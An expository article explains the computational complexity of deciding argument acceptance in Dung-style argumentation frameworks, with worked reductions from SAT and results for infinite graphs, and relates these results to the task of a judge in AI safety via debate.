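# The computational complexity of argument acceptance and what it means for judges of AI debates

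## Argument graphs, acceptance and the task of a debate judge

To decide who won a debate, a judge has to work out which claims still stand after all the replies. Researchers in formal argumentation theory, a branch of artificial intelligence, study this task by representing a dispute as a network of arguments, some of which attack others, and asking which arguments a reasonable person can accept together. Complexity theorists study how much time and memory it takes to solve problems such as this one. For most of the standard definitions of "acceptable", nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. This difficulty now matters in practice because of an AI safety proposal called debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a human or a weaker AI system picks the winner.

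*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to make local judgments about whether one statement counts against another, such as whether a late passport rules out Bali, and then combine them to decide whether Alaska survives. Combining them is trivial with four statements that each attack the one before. With forty statements that attack one another in no simple order, a judge could get every local judgment right and still not know who won.

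### Argumentation frameworks and their semantics

The standard way to make the second job precise comes from Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung wanted a mathematical version of the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. An argumentation framework is a pair $(AR, attacks)$, where $AR$ is a set of arguments and $attacks$ is a relation that holds between two arguments when the first attacks the second. It can be drawn as a directed graph, with a dot for each argument and an arrow for each attack. Dung ignores everything inside an argument and considers only what it attacks and what attacks it.

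Representing a debate as a graph of arguments and attacks is a drastic simplification. In *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin describe three steps in reasoning from a body of knowledge: constructing the arguments and attacks, deciding which arguments to accept, and drawing the conclusions. Dung's theory covers only the second step, and they warn against treating it as self-sufficient. The graph also cannot represent degrees of evidence, so a judge who finds an attack weak can leave it out but cannot give it less weight.

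The definitions build on one another:

- A set $S$ of arguments is conflict-free if no member of $S$ attacks a member of $S$, itself included.
- An argument is acceptable with respect to $S$ if $S$ attacks everything that attacks the argument. Write $F(S)$ for the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to $S$.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and $S \subseteq F(S)$. Whoever holds such a position can answer every attack on it from within the position. The empty set always qualifies.

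A semantics is a rule that selects extensions, which are sets of arguments that one can accept together. Dung defined four semantics that remain standard. A complete extension is a conflict-free set with $S = F(S)$, so it contains exactly the arguments it defends. The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension and is always unique. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

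A person can build the grounded extension of a finite graph by hand, starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, which form $F(\emptyset)$. Each round then adds the arguments that the current set defends, and the process ends when a round adds nothing new.

The first three statements of the vacation debate are A (Alaska), B (Bali) and C (the passport). C attacks B and B attacks A, but A does not attack B because the judge prefers the warmer place. Nothing attacks C, so the first round gives {C}. C attacks B, the only attacker of A, so the second round gives {A, C}. A third round changes nothing, so Alaska is accepted. If Bob then adds D, the expedited passport, D attacks C and the same procedure gives {B, D}. Bali is now accepted, and the verdicts on A, B and C are all reversed. In both cases, the resulting set is also the only complete, preferred and stable extension. Dvořák and Dunne,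 in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, note that this agreement holds for every graph without cycles, so the choice of semantics makes no difference for such graphs.

The difference between the grounded extension and admissible sets matters as soon as two arguments attack each other. In Dung's example, R is the argument that Richard Nixon is not a pacifist because he is a Republican, and Q is the argument that he is a pacifist because he is a Quaker. Each attacks the other. The grounded procedure starts with unattacked arguments, and this graph has none, so the grounded extension is empty. But {R} is admissible because R attacks its only attacker, and {Q} is admissible for the same reason.

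| Semantics | Chain: C attacks B, B attacks A | Pair: R and Q attack each other |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | {A, C} | the empty set |
| Complete | {A, C} | the empty set, {R}, {Q} |
| Preferred | {A, C} | {R}, {Q} |
| Stable | {A, C} | {R}, {Q} |

### Credulous and skeptical acceptance

When a graph has several extensions, a judge needs another rule to decide whether to accept a single argument. An argument is credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one extension, and skeptically accepted if it belongs to every extension. On the chain, both standards give the same result. On the Nixon pair, under preferred semantics, R and Q are both credulously accepted and neither is skeptically accepted. So a judge who asks whether someone can reasonably hold that Nixon is a pacifist will answer yes, and will also answer yes for the opposite claim. A judge who asks whether everyone must hold it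 will answer no for both claims. Both judges have read the debate correctly but apply different standards, so anyone who sets up a debate has to choose one.

An argument can be skeptically accepted without belonging to the grounded extension. Baroni and colleagues discuss a graph in which a and b attack each other, both attack c, and c attacks d. The grounded extension is empty, but the preferred extensions are {a, d} and {b, d}, so d is skeptically accepted. Whether a or b is accepted, it defeats c, the only attacker of d. A judge who computed only the grounded extension would miss that d is skeptically accepted.

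Under stable semantics, three arguments that attack one another in a circle have no extension. Each argument then trivially belongs to every stable extension, because there are none, so a judge who follows the definition literally must skeptically accept all three. Dvořák and Dunne mention a fix, which is to also require that at least one extension exist.

Even a small, ordinary dispute can produce these cases. A survey of Dung's theory, which has the same title as his paper with *25 years later* added, includes a medical debate with four arguments. The first recommends drug D1 because guidelines prescribe it, and the second recommends D2 because a recent trial found it more effective. The third and fourth are expert opinions that the trial's evidence is insufficient and that it is sufficient. The two recommendations attack each other, the two opinions attack each other, and the opinion that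 the evidence is insufficient also attacks the recommendation of D2. This graph has three preferred extensions. All four arguments are credulously accepted, none is skeptically accepted, and the grounded extension is empty.

Suppose the judge settles the experts' dispute. If the doubters are right, their opinion is unopposed and defeats the case for D2, so D1 wins. If the trial's defenders are right, the doubt disappears, but the two recommendations still attack each other and a smaller tie remains. Settling one dispute can therefore decide the whole debate or leave it open, and the judge can only tell which by evaluating the graph.

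### What "hard" means

Complexity theorists classify yes-or-no problems, such as "does this argument belong to some preferred extension of this graph?", by how the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. For argument graphs, the natural measure of size is $n$, the number of arguments.

P is the class of problems that some method solves in at most $n^k$ steps on an input of size $n$, for a fixed $k$. By convention these count as efficiently solvable, although a method that took $n^{100}$ steps would be useless in practice. The division is crude but marks a real difference, which Dvořák and Dunne illustrate with sorting. A program that sorts 100 numbers by swapping neighbours needs about 10,000 steps. One that tries every possible ordering may have to go through 100! of them, a number with 158 digits, which is too many for even a much faster computer. Finding the grounded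 extension is in P, because each round is quick and there are at most about as many rounds as arguments.

NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short witness that one can check in polynomial time. Credulous acceptance under preferred semantics is in NP. Someone who claims that an argument is acceptable can present an admissible set containing it, which is enough because every admissible set is part of some preferred extension. A checker only has to go through the graph's attacks to confirm that none are within the set and that the set attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. Finding the set may be much harder than checking it. A graph of 50 arguments has $2^{50}$ subsets, about a thousand trillion.

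coNP is the mirror image: every "no" has a short witness. Skeptical acceptance under stable semantics is an example, since one stable extension that leaves the argument out is enough to refute the claim, and checking that a set is stable takes little time.

Skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics fits neither pattern. A preferred extension that omits the argument would refute the claim here too, but to confirm that a set is preferred, a checker has to rule out every larger admissible set, which is itself a search. The argument is skeptically accepted exactly when, for every admissible set X, there is an admissible set Y that contains the argument and all of X. Problems of the form "for every X there is a Y", where a final check on X and Y is quick, make up the class $\Pi_2^P$. This class and its mirror image, "there is an X such that for every Y", belong to the second level of the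 polynomial hierarchy. Each further alternation of "for every" and "there is" goes up one level.

PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time, contains all of these classes. The number of alternations may now grow with the input, as it does when we ask whether White can win a game. White must have a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has another move, and so on to a win. Irving and colleagues give as examples perfect play in turn-limited Go and the simulation of a physical process over exponentially many steps when the state at each step is small.

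A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, so that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all of them. A hard problem is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. The best-known NP-complete problem is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Credulous acceptance under preferred semantics is also NP-complete, and its hardness is proved by a translation from SAT that turns a formula into a graph of arguments.

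Hardness is a worst-case claim about methods that must be fast on every input, so a problem can be NP-hard even if nearly all the inputs that arise in practice are easy. Graphs without cycles are easy, for example, because every one of Dung's semantics reduces to the grounded extension on them. Hardness theorems can't settle whether the graphs of real debates resemble the easy inputs or the hard ones, which is an empirical question.

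The usual reading of hardness also assumes that P differs from NP, which nobody has proved. If P equaled NP, then coNP and the second level of the polynomial hierarchy would equal P too. In late November 2026, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put the probability that P differs from NP at 96% (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026), up from 95% after AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture.

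Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the version of SAT in which each clause has three terms needs time that grows like $2^{cn}$, for some constant $c$ above zero and $n$ variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$. So an NP-hard problem does not necessarily take fully exponential time. This has made no practical difference so far. OpenAI announced its own refutation the day before Anthropic's paper appeared. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

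### The debate game and the two meanings of "the whole debate"

AI debate is a proposed way to train systems on tasks that their human supervisors can neither do nor check. In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, two AI debaters receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge, less capable than either debater, reads the exchange and names a winner. The judge can be a person, or a model trained to predict a person's verdicts, and the instruction can be as simple as choosing whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning. Irving and colleagues hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, so that training rewards honesty. They treat this as an empirical claim, which may hold in some settings and fail in others.

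Evaluating the whole debate can mean two things for this judge, and each is difficult for a different reason.

The argument graph can mean the debate graph, which contains all the claims and replies the debaters actually made, with an arrow for each attack. This graph is finite and often small, and a judge can read all of it. If it is hard to evaluate, that is because the arguments interact. For example, twenty pairs of mutually attacking arguments fit on one page and give $2^{20}$ preferred extensions, more than a million. If the pairs are independent, the judge can evaluate them one at a time. The difficulty arises when further arguments depend on particular combinations of winners, so that a choice in one pair limits the choices in others.

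It can also mean the tree of possible debates, which contains every line of claims and replies that the debaters could produce. Debaters write down hardly any of it. In the vacation debate, Alice and Bob never mention Bali's beaches or the mild Alaskan summer, though either could have. Irving and colleagues hold that the full reason for the right answer is this entire tree, which is far too large to show to anyone. If each statement allows ten replies, a debate of twelve statements has about a trillion possible courses.

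The tree is hard to evaluate because it has a trillion nodes, not because of interactions between its statements. Each statement replies only to the one before it, so the tree has no cycles and can be evaluated mechanically. The judge would check the final claims directly and then work backwards, accepting a claim if none of the replies to it stands. This takes one visit to each node, as on the chain from C to A.

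The two difficulties are also measured relative to different inputs. For a debate graph, the input is the graph itself, and a hardness result concerns how the work grows with the number of arguments. For a tree of possible debates, the input is only the question and the rules of the game, which may take up a few lines, but the tree they generate grows exponentially with the length of the debate. Deciding who would win with perfect play is then a problem like turn-limited Go, and its complexity corresponds to PSPACE.

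Complexity results for argument graphs do not carry over to the task of judging a debate. Preferred acceptance is NP-hard in general, but a judge who reads a single line of replies, from the opening question to a final claim that the judge checks, has an easy problem because the line is a chain. A fast method for graphs without cycles does not help with a debate tree too large to write down. How much one line reveals about the rest of the tree depends on how well the debaters chose it.

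## Why deciding which arguments are acceptable is computationally hard

A debate graph can be hard to evaluate even if it fits on one page and nobody disputes its attacks. Researchers prove this by turning a logical formula into a graph in which a particular argument is acceptable exactly when some choice of truth values makes the formula true. A fast method for evaluating graphs would therefore also solve SAT quickly, and nobody knows a fast method for SAT. Dvořák and Dunne call this construction the standard translation, and almost every hardness proof about argument graphs builds on it.

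### Turning a formula into a graph

The translation takes formulas made of clauses. A clause is a list of conditions joined by "or", and the formula is true when every clause contains at least one condition that holds. Dvořák and Dunne use an example with four variables and three clauses:

$$(y_1 \lor y_2 \lor y_3) \land (\lnot y_2 \lor \lnot y_3 \lor \lnot y_4) \land (\lnot y_1 \lor \lnot y_2 \lor y_4)$$

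Here $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". So at least one of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ must be true, at least one of $y_2$, $y_3$ and $y_4$ must be false, and if $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both true, then $y_4$ must be true.

The graph for this formula has three kinds of arguments:

- For each variable there are two arguments that attack each other: $y_i$, that the variable is true, and $\bar{y}_i$, that it is false.
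- For each clause there is an argument $c_j$, that none of the clause's conditions holds. Every condition in the clause attacks it, so $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ all attack $c_1$.
- There is one argument $\varphi$, that the whole formula is true. Every clause argument attacks it.

That makes 8 + 3 + 1 = 12 arguments. There are 20 attacks, of which 8 come from the variable pairs, 9 from the conditions in the clauses and 3 from the clause arguments.

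The graph can be read as an ordinary dispute. The argument $\varphi$ is a proposed plan, each $c_j$ is the objection that some requirement goes unmet, and each variable is an open question with two possible answers. Each attack is easy to judge on its own. "The budget is approved" and "the budget is not approved" clearly attack each other, and an answer that meets a requirement defeats the objection that nothing meets it. All the difficulty is in finding a set of answers that defeats every objection at once.

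### Sixteen extensions for sixteen assignments

A stable extension of this graph contains exactly one argument from each variable pair. It can't contain both, because they attack each other. It must contain at least one, because a stable extension attacks every argument outside it, and the only attacker of $y_i$ is $\bar{y}_i$ and vice versa. So every stable extension assigns a truth value to each of the four variables.

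These choices determine the rest of the extension. A clause argument is out if one of the chosen answers attacks it. Otherwise nothing in the extension attacks it, so it must be in. By the same rule, $\varphi$ is in exactly when all three clause arguments are out. Each of the $2^4 = 16$ truth assignments therefore gives exactly one stable extension, and there are no others.

When only $y_1$ is true, the argument $y_1$ defeats $c_1$, and $\bar{y}_2$ defeats both $c_2$ and $c_3$, so the extension is $\{y_1, \bar{y}_2, \bar{y}_3, \bar{y}_4, \varphi\}$. When all four variables are false, nothing attacks $c_1$, and the extension is $\{\bar{y}_1, \bar{y}_2, \bar{y}_3, \bar{y}_4, c_1\}$, which does not contain $\varphi$.

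Six of the sixteen assignments make the formula false. Two of them make $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ all false, two make $y_2$, $y_3$ and $y_4$ all true, and two make $y_1$ and $y_2$ true and $y_4$ false, with no overlap between these groups. The other ten make the formula true, so $\varphi$ belongs to ten of the sixteen stable extensions. These sixteen sets are also the preferred extensions, because the graph has no odd-length cycles and Dung proved that the two semantics coincide on such graphs.

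The grounded extension is empty because every argument in this graph has an attacker. A judge who used the fast round-by-round method would therefore accept nothing, even though ten different coherent positions support $\varphi$.

### Why credulous acceptance is NP-hard

The match between extensions and assignments holds for any formula of this kind. Suppose some admissible set contains $\varphi$. Every clause argument attacks $\varphi$, so the set must attack them all, and only variable arguments can do that. The set has no internal attacks, so it can't contain both answers for the same variable. Its answers, with any values for the remaining variables, therefore give an assignment that makes every clause true. Conversely, any assignment that makes the formula true gives a stable extension containing $\varphi$. Every stable extension is preferred, every preferred extension is complete and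 every complete extension is admissible, so under all four semantics $\varphi$ is credulously accepted exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

The translation takes little computation. A formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses gives $2n + m + 1$ arguments. With 100 variables and 400 clauses of three conditions each, the graph has 601 arguments and 1,800 attacks, which a program can write out almost instantly. This graph has $2^{100}$ stable extensions, about $10^{30}$. Because the translation is fast, a fast method for credulous acceptance would also give a fast method for SAT, and so for every problem in NP.

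Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. To show that $\varphi$ is credulously accepted in the twelve-argument graph, someone only has to present $\{y_1, \bar{y}_2, \varphi\}$. A judge can see that the members do not attack one another, that $y_1$ and $\bar{y}_2$ attack their opposites in return, and that together they attack all three clause arguments. For the graph with 601 arguments, the same check means going through a list of 1,800 attacks, which would take a person an afternoon and a program almost no time, however long it took to find the set.

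The hardness result comes from research on logic programs, which are sets of if-then rules that a computer can run. Dimopoulos and Torres (1993), in *Graph Theoretical Structures in Logic Programs and Default Theories*, represented a program as a directed graph, with a node for each rule and an arrow wherever one rule's conclusion blocks another rule. They showed that the accepted ways of interpreting a program correspond to structures already known in graph theory as kernels and semikernels. A kernel is a set of nodes with no arrows among them and an arrow from the set to every node outside it, so it is the same as Dung's stable extension. A semikernel also has no internal arrows, and it has an arrow back to every node that points into it, so it is the same as an admissible set. Dvořák and Dunne credit the 1996 journal version with the basic hardness results for stable and preferred semantics.

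Graphs can also be translated into formulas. *Coherence in Finite Argument Systems* (Dunne and Bench-Capon, 2002) gives a formula that is satisfiable exactly when a graph has a stable extension. It has one variable for each argument, a clause $(\lnot x \lor \lnot y)$ for each attack of $x$ on $y$, and a clause for each argument $x$ requiring that $x$ or one of its attackers be in. For the two arguments about Nixon, the formula is $(\lnot R \lor \lnot Q) \land (R \lor Q)$, which is true when exactly one of them is in. For three arguments that attack one another in a circle, the attack clauses allow at most one argument to be in and the other clauses require at least two, so the formula can't be true and there is no stable extension. Because each problem can be translated into the other, deciding whether a graph has a stable extension and deciding whether a formula is satisfiable are in this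 sense the same problem.

### One more argument makes skeptical acceptance hard

For skeptical acceptance under stable semantics, the proof needs only one more argument, $\bar{\varphi}$, which represents the statement that the formula is not true. Only $\varphi$ attacks it. Every stable extension contains exactly one of the two, so in the example $\bar{\varphi}$ belongs to the six extensions that lack $\varphi$. It belongs to every stable extension exactly when $\varphi$ belongs to none, that is, when no assignment satisfies the formula.

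The smallest such case is the contradiction "$y$ and not $y$". Its graph contains $y$, $\bar{y}$, $\varphi$, $\bar{\varphi}$, an argument $c_1$ that $y$ attacks, and an argument $c_2$ that $\bar{y}$ attacks. The two stable extensions are $\{y, c_2, \bar{\varphi}\}$ and $\{\bar{y}, c_1, \bar{\varphi}\}$. Whichever answer the judge gives about $y$, one objection survives and the plan fails, so $\bar{\varphi}$ is skeptically accepted. The grounded extension is still empty, so a judge has to consider both cases to see that $\bar{\varphi}$ is accepted.

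Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete, so skeptical acceptance under stable semantics is coNP-hard. Since it also belongs to coNP, it is coNP-complete. Sources differ slightly on whom to credit for this result. Dvořák and Dunne list it among those that follow from Dimopoulos and Torres's paper, whereas Dunne and Bench-Capon write that the paper neither states nor directly implies it, and that proving it requires minor changes to the graph.

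The same addition does not work for complete extensions. The empty set is a complete extension of this graph, so neither $\varphi$ nor $\bar{\varphi}$ belongs to every complete extension. Skeptical acceptance under complete semantics is easy on every graph, because the grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. An argument therefore belongs to every complete extension exactly when it belongs to the grounded one.

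The difference between NP and coNP affects how long a dispute has to be. Dunne and Bench-Capon discuss a formal game in which a defender asserts an argument, then a challenger and the defender take turns attacking each other's last move until someone has no legal move left. If the argument belongs to some admissible set, the defender can always win a dispute whose length matches the size of the smallest such set. If it belongs to none, the challenger's win can take a number of moves exponential in the number of arguments. For a game about skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics, they expect long disputes whichever player wins.

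### "For every, there is": skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics

The last reduction shows why preferred semantics is worse than stable semantics. It starts from a formula whose variables fall into two groups, $Y$ and $Z$, and the question is whether for every choice of values for $Y$ there is a choice for $Z$ that makes the formula true. One can picture an opponent who sets the $Y$ variables as awkwardly as possible and a player who then gets to set the $Z$ variables. This problem is complete for $\Pi_2^P$, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Dvořák and Dunne's example is

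$$\forall y_1 y_2\, \exists z_3 z_4\; (y_1 \lor y_2 \lor z_3) \land (y_2 \lor \lnot z_3 \lor \lnot z_4) \land (y_2 \lor z_3 \lor z_4)$$

where $\forall$ means "for all" and $\exists$ means "there is".

The construction begins with the standard translation, which again gives 12 arguments and 20 attacks. It then adds the argument $\bar{\varphi}$. As in the previous proof, $\varphi$ attacks $\bar{\varphi}$, but now $\bar{\varphi}$ also attacks itself and all four arguments about $z_3$ and $z_4$. The resulting graph has 13 arguments and 26 attacks.

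Because $\bar{\varphi}$ attacks itself, it can't belong to any extension, but it still attacks the $z$ arguments. The only other argument that attacks $\bar{\varphi}$ is $\varphi$, so an admissible set can contain a $z$ argument only if it also contains $\varphi$. The argument $\bar{\varphi}$ doesn't attack the $y$ arguments, and any consistent choice of them is admissible by itself.

If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both false, for example, the corresponding admissible set is $\{\bar{y}_1, \bar{y}_2\}$. It is a preferred extension only if no larger admissible set contains it. Clause arguments can't enlarge it. Each clause here contains a $z$ condition that attacks its argument, and defending against that attack would take the opposite $z$ argument. That $z$ argument requires $\varphi$, which the clause argument attacks. The set can be enlarged only by adding $\varphi$ together with $z$ arguments that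 defeat all the remaining objections, which is possible exactly when some choice of $z_3$ and $z_4$ makes the formula true.

If the player has a good reply to this choice of $y$ values, the set can be enlarged into a preferred extension that contains $\varphi$. If there is no good reply, the set is already maximal, so it is a preferred extension without $\varphi$. So $\varphi$ belongs to every preferred extension exactly when every choice of $y$ values has a good reply.

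In the example, every choice has a good reply. The table gives the number of good replies for each choice. The last column shows what happens when we change only the third clause to $(y_2 \lor \lnot z_3 \lor z_4)$.

| $y_1$ | $y_2$ | Good replies, original formula | Good replies, changed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 4 | 4 |
| false | true | 4 | 4 |
| true | false | 2 | 2 |
| false | false | 1 | 0 |

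Each good reply gives one preferred extension, so the original graph has 11, and all of them contain $\varphi$. The changed graph also has 11, but only 10 contain $\varphi$. The other is $\{\bar{y}_1, \bar{y}_2\}$, so $\varphi$ is no longer skeptically accepted.

Suppose someone shows the judge this set as a counterexample. The judge can easily see that it is admissible and lacks $\varphi$, but it only counts if it is also maximal. To confirm that, the judge has to rule out every reply. There are four replies here, and there would be $2^{50}$ with fifty $z$ variables.

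The change to the formula would not affect the verdict on $\varphi$ of a judge who used stable semantics. A stable extension has to attack $\bar{\varphi}$, and only $\varphi$ can attack it from inside an extension, so every stable extension of either graph contains $\varphi$. The set $\{\bar{y}_1, \bar{y}_2\}$ is preferred but not stable.

Dunne and Bench-Capon proved the theorem while studying this gap. Their main result is that deciding whether a graph is coherent, meaning that every preferred extension is also stable, is $\Pi_2^P$-complete. The completeness of skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics follows as a corollary. Their construction is somewhat more elaborate than the one above. It has an argument for each "and" and "or" in the formula, and it replaces the single self-attacker with three control arguments that attack one another in a circle. On coherent graphs, skeptical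 acceptance drops back to coNP, but a judge who hoped to avoid the harder semantics by first checking that preferred and stable semantics agree would face an equally hard problem in the worst case.

### The complexity of seven semantics

Three of the many alternatives to Dung's four semantics are useful for comparison. The ideal extension is the largest admissible set contained in every preferred extension. A semi-stable extension is an admissible set whose range is maximal, where a set's range consists of its members and everything they attack. A stage extension is a conflict-free set whose range is maximal, whether or not the set defends its members.

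The table draws on Dvořák and Dunne's chapter. *Making Use of Advances in Answer-Set Programming for Abstract Argumentation Systems* (Dvořák, Gaggl and colleagues, 2011) lists the same classes for preferred, semi-stable and stage semantics.

| Semantics | Is the argument in some extension? | Is it in every extension? | Is this set an extension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P-complete | P-complete | P-complete |
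| Complete | NP-complete | P-complete | in L |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete | in L |
| Preferred | NP-complete | $\Pi_2^P$-complete | coNP-complete |
| Ideal | $\Theta_2^P$-complete | $\Theta_2^P$-complete | $\Theta_2^P$-complete |
| Semi-stable | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | $\Pi_2^P$-complete | coNP-complete |
| Stage | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | $\Pi_2^P$-complete | coNP-complete |

L contains the problems in P that a program can solve with only enough working memory to keep track of a few positions in the input. $\Sigma_2^P$ contains the problems in $\Pi_2^P$ with their yes and no answers swapped. $\Theta_2^P$ lies between the first and second levels and contains the problems that a fast program could solve if it could submit one batch of NP questions and get all the answers back at once.

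Dvořák and Dunne attribute the results for complete semantics to Coste-Marquis, Devred and Marquis (2005), and those for ideal semantics to Dunne (2009). The semi-stable and stage results come from Dvořák and Woltran (2010) and from Caminada, Carnielli and Dunne (2012). Most of the other results come from Dung, from Dimopoulos and Torres, and from Dunne and Bench-Capon. Dvořák and Woltran later distinguished the problems in L from the P-complete ones.

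The table reflects two sources of hardness. The first is the number of candidate sets. Checking whether a given set is admissible, complete or stable is easy (in L). For a stable set, one only has to check that no arrow runs inside it and that an arrow from it reaches every argument outside. But there may be exponentially many sets to check, and that is enough for NP-hardness and coNP-hardness.

The other source of difficulty is maximality. Preferred, semi-stable and stage extensions must all be maximal in some respect, so to recognise one, a judge has to rule out every larger candidate. Dunne and Bench-Capon point out that even deciding whether the empty set is a preferred extension is coNP-complete. If a debater claims that nothing in the debate is acceptable, the judge may therefore have no quick way to verify it.

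Requiring maximality does not always make acceptance harder to decide. Credulous acceptance under preferred semantics stays in NP because an admissible set containing the argument is a sufficient witness. Such a set is not enough under semi-stable semantics. Suppose $a$ and $b$ attack each other, $b$ also attacks $c$, and $c$ attacks itself. Both $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ are preferred, but the range of $\{b\}$ covers all three arguments and that of $\{a\}$ only two, so $\{b\}$ is the only semi-stable extension, even though $\{a\}$ is admissible.

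Maximality also makes these semantics harder to program. Dvořák and colleagues programmed them in a logic programming language and found that the maximality tests had to be written by hand, with a technique that only specialists could follow, until a new tool handled them automatically. Problems on the first level can be translated into a single SAT formula, but those on the second level generally need a richer language or repeated calls to a SAT solver.

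Acceptance under ideal semantics is easier to decide than skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics, on the usual assumptions, even though ideal semantics is defined in terms of every preferred extension. The ideal extension is also the largest admissible set that no other admissible set attacks, so a program can compute it by finding the credulously accepted arguments and keeping those that no credulously accepted argument attacks. It then repeatedly removes arguments that the remaining set fails to defend. Only finding the credulously accepted arguments is hard, and the program can check all the arguments in parallel.

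This method is more cautious, however. In the graph from Baroni and colleagues in which $a$ and $b$ attack each other, both attack $c$, and $c$ attacks $d$, the method first keeps only $d$, then discards it because $d$ alone can't defend itself against $c$. The ideal extension is therefore empty, although $d$ belongs to both preferred extensions.

Grounded semantics is the easiest in the table for finding an extension, but deciding acceptance under it is still P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in P. The proof uses chains of if-then rules. Dvořák and Dunne's example has the rules "x holds", "if x and y then z" and "if y and z then x", and the question is whether z follows. In the corresponding graph, the argument for a rule enters the grounded extension once earlier rounds have established everything the rule depends on. Here the procedure accepts "x holds" and stops because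 nothing establishes y, so z does not follow. Each round can depend on the one before it, and computer scientists doubt that dividing the work can speed up P-complete problems much. So even under grounded semantics, splitting a large debate graph among many judges may not save much time in the worst case.

### Debates that never end

The discussion so far has assumed a finite graph. But a dispute in science or law can keep acquiring arguments indefinitely, and a system that builds arguments from rules can generate infinitely many from a finite list of facts. *Complexity in Finitary Argumentation* (Andrews and San Mauro, 2025) studies infinite graphs as an idealisation of such cases, and mentions AI-driven dialogue as one of them. For infinite graphs, the question becomes whether a program can decide at all which arguments are acceptable, rather than how long it takes.

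For infinite graphs in general, the problem is about as hard as it could be. If a program can tell, for any two arguments, whether one attacks the other, then deciding whether an argument belongs to some admissible, complete or stable extension is complete for the class $\Sigma_1^1$, which contains questions of the form "is there an infinite set such that...". Andrews and San Mauro stress that no finite computation gives any useful evidence for or against accepting the argument.

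The questions become much easier for finitary graphs, which Dung defined in his original paper. In a finitary graph, each argument has finitely many attackers, although there may be infinitely many arguments. Andrews and San Mauro also require that a program can produce the full list of attackers for any given argument. Under these conditions, for many of the questions, a program can confirm either every "yes" or every "no" in finite time. Xu and Luo (2026) extended the analysis to preferred semantics in *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks*.

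| Question about an argument in a finitary graph | Class | What a program can confirm in finite time |
|---|---|---|
| Is it in the grounded extension? | $\Sigma_1^0$-complete | every "yes" |
| Is it in every complete extension, or in every stable one? | $\Sigma_1^0$-complete | every "yes" |
| Is it in some admissible, complete, stable or preferred extension? | $\Pi_1^0$-complete | every "no" |
| Is it in every preferred extension? | in $\Pi_1^1$, exact class unknown | unknown |

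In a single line of replies, $a_1$ attacks $a_0$, $a_2$ attacks $a_1$, and so on. If the line stops, the last argument has no attacker, and working backwards from it shows that $a_0$ stands if the number of replies is even and falls if it is odd. If the line never stops, the even-numbered arguments form one stable extension and the odd-numbered arguments form another, so $a_0$ is credulously accepted. If $a_0$ is unacceptable, a judge who follows the replies one at a time will find out in finite time. But if the replies go on forever, $a_0$ is acceptable and the judge can never be certain of this, because the next reply might be the last.

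This reverses the situation in finite graphs, where credulous acceptance is the problem whose "yes" answers have short witnesses. The witness is an admissible set that contains the argument, and in an infinite graph every such set may be infinite.

The proof represents the search for an extension as a tree where each branch is a series of decisions about which arguments are in and how the set answers each attack. An extension corresponds to an infinite branch. In a finitary graph there are only finitely many ways to answer each attack, so the tree has finitely many branches at each point. By König's lemma, if such a tree has no infinite branch, all its branches end by some fixed depth. So if no extension exists, a program can detect this by exploring the tree level by level until every branch has ended.

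Without the restriction, this reasoning fails. A tree can have infinitely many branches starting at its root, one of length 1, one of length 2 and so on. None of these branches is infinite, but every level of the tree contains a node, so a program searching level by level would never find an empty level.

Xu and Luo show that in these graphs a program can compute the result of any round in the construction of the grounded extension. Dung proved that in a finitary graph every argument in the grounded extension enters after a finite number of rounds. So a program that computes round after round will eventually find any argument that belongs to the extension, but it may run forever if the argument doesn't belong.

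Even in finitary graphs, deciding whether an argument belongs to some infinite conflict-free set is $\Sigma_1^1$-complete, as hard as in the general case. Questions about infinite admissible sets become much easier, because of a theorem that Andrews and San Mauro found surprising. It states that a finitary graph has an infinite admissible set exactly when infinitely many of its arguments belong to some admissible set. This holds even if the admissible sets found for those arguments are all finite and attack one another.

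Skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics is again the exception. Xu and Luo prove an upper bound of $\Pi_1^1$, which is at the same level as the classes for unrestricted infinite graphs. They don't prove a matching hardness result, so the problem may be easier than this bound suggests.

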